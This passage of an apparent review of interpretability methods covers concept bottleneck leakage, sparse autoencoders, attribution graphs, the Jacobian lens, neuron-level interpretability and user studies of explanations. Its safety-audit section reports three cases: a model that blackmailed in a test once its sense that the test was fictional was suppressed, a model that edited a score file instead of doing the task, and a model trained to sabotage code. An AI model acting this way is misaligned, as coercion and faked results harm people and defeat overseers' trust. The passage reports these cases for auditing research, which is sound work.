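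*Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) adds the same ability to a trained bottleneck through a small extra module, without retraining the rest of the model. Vandenhirtz and colleagues also propose, as future work, including a side channel in the distribution. In the cardinal example, marking the plumage as red might then reduce the 8 points for blue jay as well. Any remaining points would still count towards the prediction without being tied to a named concept.

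## Do concept scores carry only what their names say?

Correcting a concept works as a user expects only if its score measures the named concept and nothing else. Suppose a bottleneck must tell crows from ravens, and its only concept is "wing is black". Both birds have black wings, so the true value is 1 for both and cannot separate them. But the model's scores are decimals. If the backbone recognises the species from the beak, it can give crows a score of 0.91 and ravens 0.97. With the logit for crow fixed at 0, the next layer can then learn

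logit for raven = 100 × (score − 0.94)

This gives −3 for a crow and 3 for a raven, so the model assigns a 95 per cent probability to the right species. If a designer rounds both scores to 1, the next layer receives the same input for both birds, so it cannot distinguish them.

Joint training rewards this hidden code. Lowering the crow's score from 0.97 to 0.91 raises the usual logarithmic concept loss by only 0.06, while the task loss falls from 0.69, the loss from guessing, to 0.05.

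The code can also make a sensible correction cause an error. A user who sees a score of 0.91 for a plainly black wing might set it to 1. The logit then rises by 9, from −3 to 6, and the model classifies the crow as a raven with 99.8 per cent probability. The rise equals the weight of 100 times the change of 0.09 in the score, so causal faithfulness holds. Semantic faithfulness fails because the score also carries information about the beak, which the name "wing is black" omits.

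### One concept doing the work of ten

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, trained bottleneck models to grade knee X-rays from a single concept at a time. For comparison, they also predicted the grade from the concept's true value, which shows how much information about the grade the concept itself contains. The table gives the typical error, measured in grades, and its range over the ten concepts.

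| Model | One concept | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

The joint model did nearly as well with any one concept as with all ten, so each score, though named after a single feature of the knee, contained much of the network's information about the grade. The other two models' errors stayed close to those for the true concept values.

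But training the two parts separately does not always prevent leakage. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits. They trained one network to score the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5", then a second to tell odd digits from even ones using only those scores. Both concepts were false for every image, so accuracy should have been 50 per cent, but it was 69 per cent. A score depends on how far an image lies from the concept's boundary. A 9, for example, may look more like a 4 than a 0 does, and the second network can use that difference.

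Missing concepts make leakage worse. In another test, the task was to say whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the bottleneck had concepts for only the first two. A model using only the true values of those two concepts can score at most 0.875, where 1 is perfect. The jointly trained bottleneck scored 0.999, because both concept scores also carried information about the third number. Mahinpei and colleagues added an unlabelled slot for the missing concept, but the slot did not reliably capture it.

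*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) attributes leakage to concept lists that do not fully determine the answer. Incomplete lists cannot be the only cause, because Mahinpei and colleagues found some mixing between the scores even when all three concepts were present.

### Rounding the scores

*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested rounding concept scores on artificial data whose concepts gave no information about the answer. Accuracy was high with decimal scores but fell to about 50 per cent with rounded ones, as expected when the concepts are uninformative.

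On real tasks, rounding can also remove useful information. Most bottlenecks predict each concept separately, so they cannot represent the fact that an animal with fur will not have scales. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) therefore introduces an *autoregressive* model, which decides the concepts one at a time and uses each yes-or-no answer to predict the next. It draws 200 sets of answers for each input and averages the resulting predictions. The table shows accuracy on birds, in per cent.

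| Model | All 112 concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Decimal scores, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9 | 82.7 |
| Decimal scores, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1 | 82.1 |
| Yes-or-no concepts | 68.0 | 79.5 |
| Yes-or-no concepts, autoregressive | 81.4 | 81.7 |

The model in the second row almost never got every concept right, yet it identified the species correctly about as often as the best model. When Havasi and colleagues supplied true concept values, the joint models got worse and the autoregressive model improved. The autoregressive model was also slightly more accurate than the joint models at predicting a hospital score that warns of a patient's decline.

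This repair removes the hidden decimals, keeps accuracy within a point of the best leaky model and makes corrections more useful. Part of its accuracy on birds may come from its more flexible final layer, since the models with decimal scores had only a linear one. Training is slower, taking about seven times as long per pass through the hospital data. The stochastic bottleneck described earlier also passes on yes-or-no concepts, and *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that this model avoids the slow one-at-a-time procedure.

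In both of these tests, the concepts were sufficient to determine the answer. When Havasi and colleagues withheld some of them, the autoregressive model lost accuracy. They recovered it with a side channel of unnamed yes-or-no values, and corrections still worked. To show how much a model needs this channel, they define

completeness = I(answer; concepts) ÷ I(answer; concepts and input)

where I, the *mutual information*, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The score is 1 if the concepts contain everything relevant in the input, and 0 for "wing is black" in the crow and raven example. A user who needs a full explanation can average out the side channel and accept the lower accuracy.

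### Why accuracy cannot validate a concept list

Even when rounded to yes or no, concept scores can carry more than their names say, because many answers together can identify a case whatever the questions are. Eight answers have 256 possible combinations, more than the 200 species in the bird dataset. Mahinpei and colleagues drew 100 random boundaries through a set of digit images and treated the side on which each image fell as a concept. These meaningless concepts predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 78.3 per cent accuracy as yes-or-no values and 92.4 per cent as decimal scores.

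Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved a general version of this result for linear layers. Suppose the hidden state has *d* numbers and each of *k* concept scores is a random weighted sum of them. A linear output layer on those scores can then imitate any linear classifier on the hidden state, with an expected squared error of at most

V · (1 − k/d) · ‖w‖² if k < d, and 0 if k ≥ d

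where *w* is the classifier's list of weights and V is the largest variance of the hidden states in any direction.

In the small bird classifier, the hidden state was 2, 0, 1 and the logit for cardinal was 3.5. We can compute three arbitrary scores from the hidden state: the first number plus the second (2), the second plus the third (1), and the first plus the third (3). Weights of 0, −1 and 1.5 on these scores give −1 + 4.5 = 3.5, and the same weights reproduce the cardinal logit for every other photograph. A designer could name the three scores "red plumage", "pointed crest" and "barred wing" without changing any prediction.

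Srivastava and colleagues therefore propose comparing models at the same *number of effective concepts*, which is the average number of non-zero weights per class. The table gives accuracy in per cent with a limit of five effective concepts. The label-free model takes its concepts from GPT-3.

| Data and backbone | Random concepts | Label-free | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.0 | 52.9 | 59.7 |
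| Birds, CLIP | 25.4 | 31.4 | 60.4 |
| ImageNet, standard | 41.5 | 60.3 | 73.2 |
| Birds, standard | 68.9 | 53.5 | 75.8 |

Under the limit, random concepts usually score far below the other methods, but in the last row they beat the label-free model and came within 7 points of VLG-CBM. Using few concepts is therefore not enough to show that they are meaningful, and a fair test also needs a comparison with random concepts.

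Limiting the concepts during training also makes a short explanation more accurate. When Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights for each class, 49 per cent of the label-free model's decisions on birds changed, compared with 0.12 per cent of VLG-CBM's. A user who saw only the label-free model's top five concepts would often miss evidence that decided the outcome.

### Do the scores rest on the right evidence?

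VLG-CBM uses an object detector to check that a concept is visible before marking it as present in a training photograph. However, the detector looks only for concepts that a language model has listed for the photograph's class. If "shaggy throat" is listed only for ravens, the detector can never mark it as present in a crow, so the label partly encodes the species. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* identifies this as a remaining source of leakage. In its method, a multimodal language model labels up to 1,000 examples of each concept, which are chosen to avoid favouring particular classes. The resulting models were more accurate than earlier bottlenecks that used equally few concepts per decision.

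The standard bird labels have a similar weakness because they are the same for every bird of a species. A network can recognise a crow by its beak and predict black legs even when a branch hides them. When Margeloiu and colleagues checked for this problem with saliency maps, the map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird and the map for "leg colour" missed the legs, in both joint and independent models. They warn, however, that saliency maps may be poorly suited to this task. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) also found that the concepts did not correspond to distinct regions, whichever way the model was trained.

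Results on chest X-rays provide some evidence that the labels cause this problem. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) found that models trained on labels shared by a whole class had very similar saliency maps for every concept. With labels for individual X-rays, different concepts depended on different features, although some maps still highlighted the wrong area.

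Rounding the scores cannot fix this fault. A model may correctly score "legs are black" as 1 for every ordinary crow and still wrongly score it as 1 for an unusual crow with pale legs.

People can check whether a concept's name fits the images that activate it most. In *Show and Tell* (2025), 25 users looked at five such images for each concept and rated the names as more accurate than automatic labels for parts of a standard network. This kind of test can expose a badly named concept, but it wouldn't reveal the difference between scores of 0.91 and 0.97 for "black wings", since all the images would show black wings.

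### Measuring leakage

*Measuring What Matters* uses two measures based on mutual information. *Concept-task leakage* is the information a predicted concept carries about the answer, minus the information its true value carries. *Interconcept leakage* is the same difference for pairs of concepts. With equal numbers of crows and ravens, the true value of "wing is black" carries no information about the species, but the leaky score carries one bit, so the concept-task leakage is one bit.

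On the robot benchmark, concept-task leakage was 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck and 0.098 for a concept embedding model, with one training run each. Another design scored 0.002, but it predicted the answer from the image rather than from its concepts, so a low leakage score doesn't show that the concepts explain the prediction.

Leakage also varies between datasets. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) reports that VLG-CBM had little leakage on pictures of simple shapes, where it predicted the answers poorly, but 92 per cent leakage on photographs of celebrities. Accurate concept scores can still carry extra information. On the celebrity data, a simple baseline had the most leakage even though its concept scores were more accurate than those of the other models built with vision-language models.

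### When is leakage harmless?

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that real concept lists are usually incomplete, so a model without leakage will often be too inaccurate to use. On this view, leakage is *benign* if the extra information supplies what the concepts leave out and the information about each concept sits in the part that a correction replaces. A correction destroys the crow and raven code, because one number holds both the wing and the beak.

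Espinosa Zarlenga adds a second task loss to encourage benign leakage. This loss is computed after replacing every concept score with its true value, which trains the model to predict well from corrected concepts while still using the extra information. In one test with only 22 bird concepts and 500 unlabelled numbers, the model reached 73.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 47.6 per cent for an independent bottleneck, and its concept scores were almost as accurate as the bottleneck's. Correcting concepts raised its accuracy further. On average, 4.3 of its five largest weights for a species matched those of the independent model, compared with 2.0 without the added loss.

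These results show that corrections can still work despite leakage, but not that the named concepts determine the predictions, because hundreds of smaller weights on the unlabelled numbers can together outweigh the five largest. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a strict bottleneck with the same incomplete list explains no more and predicts worse. But a strict bottleneck's predictions depend only on its concepts, so a user can see which concepts led to a mistake.

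Keeping the extra information in separate numbers protects semantic faithfulness, because no concept name is misleading as long as the explanation reports those numbers' contribution as a residual. Whether the leakage is harmless also depends on what leaks. Beak shape is legitimate evidence for identifying a bird, but a lender should not judge credit by an applicant's gender. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcuts and unfairness are real concerns, but sets them aside as problems of neural networks in general. A lender that must state its principal reasons for refusing credit cannot set them aside, because gender could affect the refusal through the unlabelled numbers even if every named concept were accurate.

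## How does post-hoc decomposition explain a standard model, and how far can it be trusted?

Designers build or train prototype networks and concept bottlenecks to have readable parts. Researchers using post-hoc decomposition look for such parts in a standard network after training.

### Why one neuron can respond to several things

The obvious parts of a model to examine are its *neurons*, the units in a layer that each compute one number. Many neurons respond to things that seem unrelated. The best-known example, in the image classifier InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

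The usual explanation is the *superposition hypothesis*, which Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, state as follows. A network represents more features of its input than a hidden state has numbers, by giving each feature a direction instead of a neuron. A hidden state *x* is then a sum

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

where the *f*s are the directions and the *a*s are the strengths of the features, nearly all of them zero for any one input.

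Suppose a hidden state holds only two numbers, but a bird classifier needs three features:

| Feature | Direction |
|---|---|
| Red plumage | (1, 0) |
| Pointed crest | (−0.5, 0.87) |
| Barred wing | (−0.5, −0.87) |

A photograph that shows only red plumage, at strength 2, has the hidden state (2, 0). A later layer can measure each feature by multiplying the hidden state by that feature's direction, entry by entry, and adding up the results. This gives 2 for red plumage and −1 for the other two features, so a layer that ignores negative values detects only red plumage. If the bird also has a crest at strength 2, the hidden state becomes (1, 1.74), and the layer measures both features at only about 1 instead of 2. Because the features interfere with each other in this way, the scheme works well only when few of them occur together. The first number in the hidden state changes with all three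 features, so it doesn't represent any single one.

### Rebuilding a hidden state from a few features

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions from a large collection of hidden states. Its encoder turns a hidden state into a list of feature strengths *z*, called the code, and its decoder rebuilds the hidden state from that code:

z = ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec · z + b_dec

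ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

The first term penalises poor rebuilding and the second penalises codes with many or large strengths.

Suppose an autoencoder has learned the three directions above, both *b* terms are zero, and λ is 0.1. The codes (2, 0, 0) and (3, 1, 1) both rebuild the hidden state (2, 0) exactly, but the first has a loss of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 and the second has a loss of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The penalty therefore favours "red plumage" alone over a mixture of all three features.

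Real autoencoders are much larger. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders with 73,728 features for Gemma-2-2B, a small language model whose hidden states hold 2,304 numbers. Between 80 and 320 of the features were active at a time. Each autoencoder took about 12 hours to train on one graphics processor. Other researchers have applied the method to production models, including Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4.

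The features have no names at first, so a person or a language model reads the texts that activate a feature most and writes a description, such as "legal terminology". A second model can then test how well the description predicts the feature's activity on new text. The features also rebuild *x* imperfectly, and the difference between *x* and *x̂* is a residual that no feature explains.

### Tracing features from layer to layer

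An autoencoder describes a hidden state but not how the model computed it. A *transcoder* also uses sparse features, but it learns to reproduce the output of a layer of neurons instead of rebuilding a hidden state. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a version with 30 million features to study Anthropic's production model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced the model's neurons with these features to get a *replacement model*, then used it to draw an *attribution graph* for each prompt, showing which features influence one another and the output. They then removed minor connections and grouped related features by hand.

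When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The graph also showed a more direct route from Dallas to "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered "Sacramento".

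The graph leaves two things unexplained. The first is the difference between the replacement model and the original, which the graph represents as *error nodes*. These contribute to the output, but nobody can interpret them. The second is the original model's attention patterns, which move information between words. The graph copies these patterns, so it can show that information came from the word "Dallas" but not why the model attended to that word.

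Some connections may also exist only in the replacement model. Tests on the original model can reveal these connections, but not always. The method holds the earlier layers at chosen values, which guarantees some of the predicted effects. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's actual output.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and its published examples come from those successes. Failing to find a feature doesn't show that the model lacks it. In about half of the poems examined, the researchers found features for a rhyming word before the model began the line that ended with it. In the other half, the model may not have planned the rhyme, or the transcoder used to extract features may have lacked the feature.

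### Hidden states read as words

In July 2026, Anthropic introduced another way to choose the directions. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the *Jacobian lens*, which links each direction to a token in the model's vocabulary. For each layer, researchers measure how a tiny change to a hidden state changes the final hidden states at that position and later ones. They average this effect over a thousand prompts to get a matrix *J*. To read a hidden state *h*, they compute

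scores = softmax(W_U · norm(J · h))

where *norm* rescales the numbers, W_U is the model's own output layer, and softmax turns logits into probabilities. The highest-scoring tokens are the words that the hidden state, on average, makes the model more likely to produce now or later. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* defines the *J-space* as everything that a few of these directions can express when added together with positive weights.

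Defining each direction by its effect on the output partly answers the objection that a feature may have no role in the computation. However, that effect is an average over many texts and is exact only for tiny changes, so researchers still need to test individual cases.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports several such tests. In one, the model had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider", a word that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the "spider" direction with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency to match.

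The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When researchers removed its contents, the model still wrote fluently and recalled facts from a passage, but its multi-step reasoning almost disappeared. Information in the J-space can also exist elsewhere in the model. When researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space while the model read a Spanish passage, it named Victor Hugo as an author in the passage's language but continued the passage in Spanish. An auditor who sees no sign of a concept in the J-space therefore cannot conclude that the model is not using it. The lens also covers only concepts that fit in a single token, unless researchers extend it, and its readings are mostly meaningless in the first third of the layers.

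Anthropic has used the lens in safety audits. In one invented scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read emails showing that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" as the model read, and the model never threatened blackmail. When researchers suppressed the directions for these and similar words, it sometimes did, which suggests that its good behaviour depended partly on signs that the situation was a test.

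In another case, from the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance but edited the score file instead. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values. This is weaker evidence than the blackmail test because it shows only that the word and the behaviour occurred together. In a model that researchers had trained to sabotage code, the lens also showed "secretly" and "fraud", even on ordinary requests, but it did not show them in an unmodified model.

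### Random features that score almost as well

Researchers rarely know a real model's true features, so they usually cannot check whether an autoencoder has found them. Korznikov and colleagues therefore built artificial hidden states from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave four types of autoencoder the correct number of features and the correct sparsity.

When every direction was equally common, three of the four types accounted for about 67 per cent of the variation in the hidden states but found almost none of the directions (one found 3 out of 3,200). The fourth type, which keeps a fixed number of features for each input, found 99.9 per cent of them. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types accounted for 71 per cent of the variation. The best found 43 per cent of the directions and the others only 7 to 9 per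 cent, almost all of them common ones. An audit could therefore miss a dangerous behaviour that depends on a rare feature.

Korznikov and colleagues then compared autoencoders trained on real language models with versions whose features were partly random. Some had a fixed random encoder or decoder. In others, the decoder's directions could move only a limited distance from a random start. Higher scores are better:

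| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the hidden state | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Predicting a feature's activity from its description | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted changes to the output | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results show that good scores on these tests are poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own features. Random concepts caused the same problem for concept bottlenecks. The trained features may still be meaningful, because even the partly random versions learn a good deal. A direction that must keep a cosine of 0.8 with its random start can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a useful direction, which is a strong match among vectors with thousands of entries.

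Korznikov and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which Paulo and Belrose found that an autoencoder's features depend heavily on its random starting values. Two runs on the same model can therefore produce different lists of features, and a good score does not show which list to believe. Korznikov and colleagues cite two more 2025 studies, AxBench by Wu and colleagues and a Google DeepMind report by Smith and colleagues, as evidence that autoencoders perform poorly in practical uses such as steering a model's behaviour or detecting a concept in its hidden states.

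### Are the neurons readable after all?

Autoencoders would be unnecessary if individual neurons were readable. Cammarata makes this argument in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that drew wide attention in October 2026. The essay argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition, including some that Cammarata had helped to publish. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report by MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron that fires for both cats and cars is responding to a V shape found in both.

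Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, retrained the network with newer architectural improvements but the same size and training data, and found that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were now easy to interpret. In smaller versions, one neuron responded to many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for different kinds. Superposition would instead predict that a network with too few neurons uses the same neuron for unrelated things.

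In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90 per cent of neurons had one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Another 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The new figures depend on what counts as one job, since a neuron for the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata calls the whole argument a working hypothesis.

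*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from Goodfire, followed in November. It found that removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in each pass raised the loss of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by only 2.9 per cent. AI agents then wrote a short description of what each neuron does. Given the description, another model could, with 95 per cent accuracy, distinguish passages in which the neuron fires from random text.

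That test is easy to pass, because a vague description such as "American places" would separate passages about Colorado from most random text. A harder test used the description to simulate a neuron's activity token by token where the neuron fired strongly. Putting the simulated values into the model repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons serve several unrelated functions.

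Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the output rather than what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking tool and the fourth Gospel, but it adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and John the author. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. However, researchers usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, so a description of one neuron rarely explains an answer.

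*Media Monitor* also reports three critics' reactions to the October essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall outlook.

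The November experiments partly answer Potts, because they test the claim on working language models. They do not answer Hilton, because knowing what each neuron does is different from knowing how millions of them produce a decision together. Cammarata agrees that the role of combinations is an open question. testingthewaters (2026) adds in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the techniques work on those laboratories' models, whose architectures are not public.

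Unlike autoencoder features, neurons are part of the model's own computation, so an explanation in terms of neurons needs no replacement model. But standard training does not require a neuron to have a simple meaning, so the meaning assigned to each neuron still needs evidence.

### Combining decomposition with built-in concepts

Decomposition does not require changing the model, so it does not reduce its accuracy, and anyone with access to the hidden states can try it. It can also be applied to inner layers. The step from Dallas to Texas happened inside the model, so a concept layer placed just before the output would not show it.

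Madsen and colleagues point out the main weakness, which is that nothing in standard training ensures that the model uses the extracted features. A sparse feature may reconstruct a hidden state without being a causal unit of the computation, and the results with partly random features support this objection. Some researchers have compared prototypes directly with an autoencoder in a language model, and others have built hybrids of the two approaches.

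Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, put a sparse autoencoder inside an image classifier. The later layers receive only the rebuilt hidden state, so the part that the autoencoder fails to rebuild never reaches the output. The rest of the network uses *B-cos* layers, in which a unit with weights *w*, scaled to length 1, computes

output = (w · x) × |cos(w, x)|^(B − 1)

For a given input, the cosine is a fixed number, so each layer multiplies its input by a set of weights. Multiplying these weights through the later layers splits each logit exactly into contributions from the concepts. In one photograph of a school bus, for example, the colour yellow contributed 4.3 per cent of the logit for "school bus".

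Even when concept contributions sum exactly to the output, they do not always predict what happens when a concept is removed. Suppose B is 2, *w* is (1, 0) and *x* is (3, 4). The cosine is 0.6, so the output is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, all of it from the first entry. The second entry contributes nothing, yet setting it to zero raises the cosine to 1 and the output to 3. The contributions correctly describe the arithmetic for one input, but establishing causal faithfulness also requires testing how the output responds to changes. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues report that their contributions measure a concept's importance better than earlier approximations. In their user study, people also found the concepts easier to interpret than those of other methods. FaCT requires a network built from B-cos layers, so it gives up one advantage of post-hoc decomposition, which is that it works on standard models.

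*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) leaves the model unchanged and puts the concept layer in a separate explainer. An encoder takes hidden states from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and keeps the 16 strongest of 32,768 concepts at each token. A decoder, an adapted copy of the same language model, receives only those concepts and a question about the model's behaviour.

Huang and colleagues first train the encoder and decoder on 48-token passages of web text. The encoder reads the model's hidden states for the middle 16 tokens, and the decoder learns to predict the last 16 from the resulting concepts. They then train the decoder to answer questions about what the model assumes about a user, such as the user's job. On questions about gender and age, which were left out of this second stage, the decoder eventually matched an explainer with access to the full hidden states.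 The concepts were easier to interpret than an autoencoder's when training data was scarce, but with more data, autoencoders with 50 active features did better.

The decoder's explanation can contradict the model's own. When the model refused a harmful request, its stated reason was typically the user's safety, whereas the decoder's explanation was legal liability, and concepts related to liability were active. Huang and colleagues treat this as a sign of a hidden influence, though a concept can help to predict a refusal without causing it. The concept labels can also be misleading. In one example where the model assumed that a user was male, the relevant concepts' descriptions mentioned the names "Jeff" and "Luis", neither of which appeared in the conversation. The sparse layer lets an auditor trace the decoder's answer to a few concepts, but the original model still computes its output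 from the full hidden state.

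## Do the explanations help people judge the model?

An explanation can be true of a model and still not help the person reading it. User studies can test whether it helps in several ways. In *simulation*, people see the explanation and try to work out what the model predicted. In *error detection*, they decide whether a prediction is right. A study can also measure *team accuracy*, the share of final decisions that are correct when a person decides with the model's help.

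Catching more errors does not always lead to better decisions. Suppose a model names the species in 100 photographs and gets 80 right. A user who accepts every answer judges 80 of them correctly. A user who accepts 90 per cent of the right answers and rejects half of the wrong ones judges 72 + 10 = 82 correctly. A more cautious user who accepts 75 per cent of the right answers and rejects 75 per cent of the wrong ones judges 60 + 15 = 75 correctly, fewer than the user who accepts every answer.

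Asking people how convincing they find an explanation doesn't measure whether it helps them judge the model. They may be convinced without being able to predict the model's answer, and explanations for wrong answers may be as convincing as those for right ones. People also misreport their own behaviour. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites research by Gaube and colleagues in which clinicians said they were sceptical of AI advice but relied on it anyway.

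### Prototypes and heat maps

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) recruited 950 people online to judge explanations of image classifiers. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and decided whether the prediction was right. In another, they saw four candidate species for a photograph, each with its own explanation, and tried to pick the correct one. They did not see the species' names, so they had to rely on the explanations. The table gives results on birds, in per cent.

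| Explanation | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Correct species picked from four |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2 | 53.6 | 54.5 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0 | 62.8 | 33.8 |
| BagNet heat map | 75.6 | 57.6 | 45.6 |
| Grad-CAM heat map | 72.4 | 67.2 | 71.2 |

Participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every kind of explanation. Grad-CAM, the only post-hoc method of the four, gave the best result in the second task, but the last column covers only photographs that the model had classified correctly. When the model was wrong, Grad-CAM users picked the correct species 26.4 per cent of the time, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Kim and colleagues did not run that test for the prototype models.

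Participants still wanted explanations. On average, they would have switched to a model without them only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses, or 10.9 points for high-risk ones.

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, objected that HIVE hid the similarity scores and grouped the prototypes by class, which is not how the models use them. They showed people a photograph's ten strongest prototypes in order, with relative scores and a number for each prototype's class, and asked which class the model had predicted. Participants were right 96 per cent of the time for ProtoPNet, between 85 and 93 per cent for three similar models, and only 49 per cent for ProtoPool, whose prototypes can belong to several classes.

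These figures probably make the models look better than they are. Davoodi and colleagues used only images for which the top ten prototypes alone led to the same prediction as the full set. For ProtoPool, 12 per cent of bird images met this condition. Participants could also succeed without looking at the pictures, by noting which class number appeared most often near the top.

The results were much worse when participants saw prototypes beside the image regions the model had matched to them and judged whether the two were similar. They accepted 43 per cent of the matches for TesNet, 40 per cent for ProtoPNet and 32 to 37 per cent for the other four prototype models. The prototypes often made sense on their own, since people thought 95 per cent of TesNet's marked a relevant part of the object. Kim and colleagues likewise found almost no correlation (0.06) between ProtoTree's similarity scores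 and people's ratings. These findings agree with the technical tests described earlier. People can follow how a prototype network adds up its evidence but often cannot see why it counted a match as evidence.

### Neighbours and matched patches

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 laypeople whether a standard classifier's labels were right. Everyone saw the label and the model's confidence. Some also saw a heat map or the three nearest training images from the predicted class. A third of the labels were right, a third were ordinary mistakes, and a third were mistakes the researchers caused by adding faint noise to the image.

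On everyday objects, people who saw neighbours were right 76.1 per cent of the time, compared with 72.4 per cent for confidence alone and 72.6 and 73.9 per cent for two kinds of heat map. On dog breeds, neighbours reduced accuracy from 61.7 to 57.2 per cent. The noisy images seem to explain much of this drop, because the neighbours often showed a breed almost identical to the real one. On ordinary dog photographs, weighted to match how often the classifier is right in practice, people who saw neighbours were right 82.9 per cent of the time, compared with 81.1 per cent for a rule that accepted every label above a fixed confidence.

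Those neighbours were post-hoc, since the classifier had not used them to decide. In *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022) tested models that do use neighbours to decide, with 709 participants. One of their designs, CHM-Corr, takes the 50 nearest training images, re-ranks them by their five best-matching pairs of patches, and picks the most common label among the top 20. Users see five of the images with the matching patches outlined. Half of the predicted labels in the study were wrong.

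| Explanation | Objects judged correctly (per cent) | Birds judged correctly (per cent) | Wrong bird labels rejected (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard network) | 81.6 | 65.5 | 41.2 |
| Nearest neighbours | 75.8 | 64.8 | 33.2 |
| Matched patches (CHM-Corr) | 77.2 | 69.7 | 53.5 |

On everyday objects, people did best with no explanation, perhaps because they already knew what the objects looked like. On birds, matched patches helped. Each classifier makes its own mistakes, so the groups judged different images, which may explain some of the differences. A fairer comparison is between people who saw the same CHM-Corr neighbours with and without the outlines. On birds, those without the outlines scored 65.7 per cent, 4 points lower than those with them, so the outlines themselves were useful.

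### Why a good match can mislead

Showing people plain neighbours made them *less* likely to reject wrong bird labels than showing them no explanation. This is *overreliance*, or following a model even when it is wrong. The method picks training images from the predicted class that resemble the photograph, so they will look like a good match whether or not the label is right. A user who sees five terns of one species that resemble the photograph does not learn that another species resembles it just as closely.

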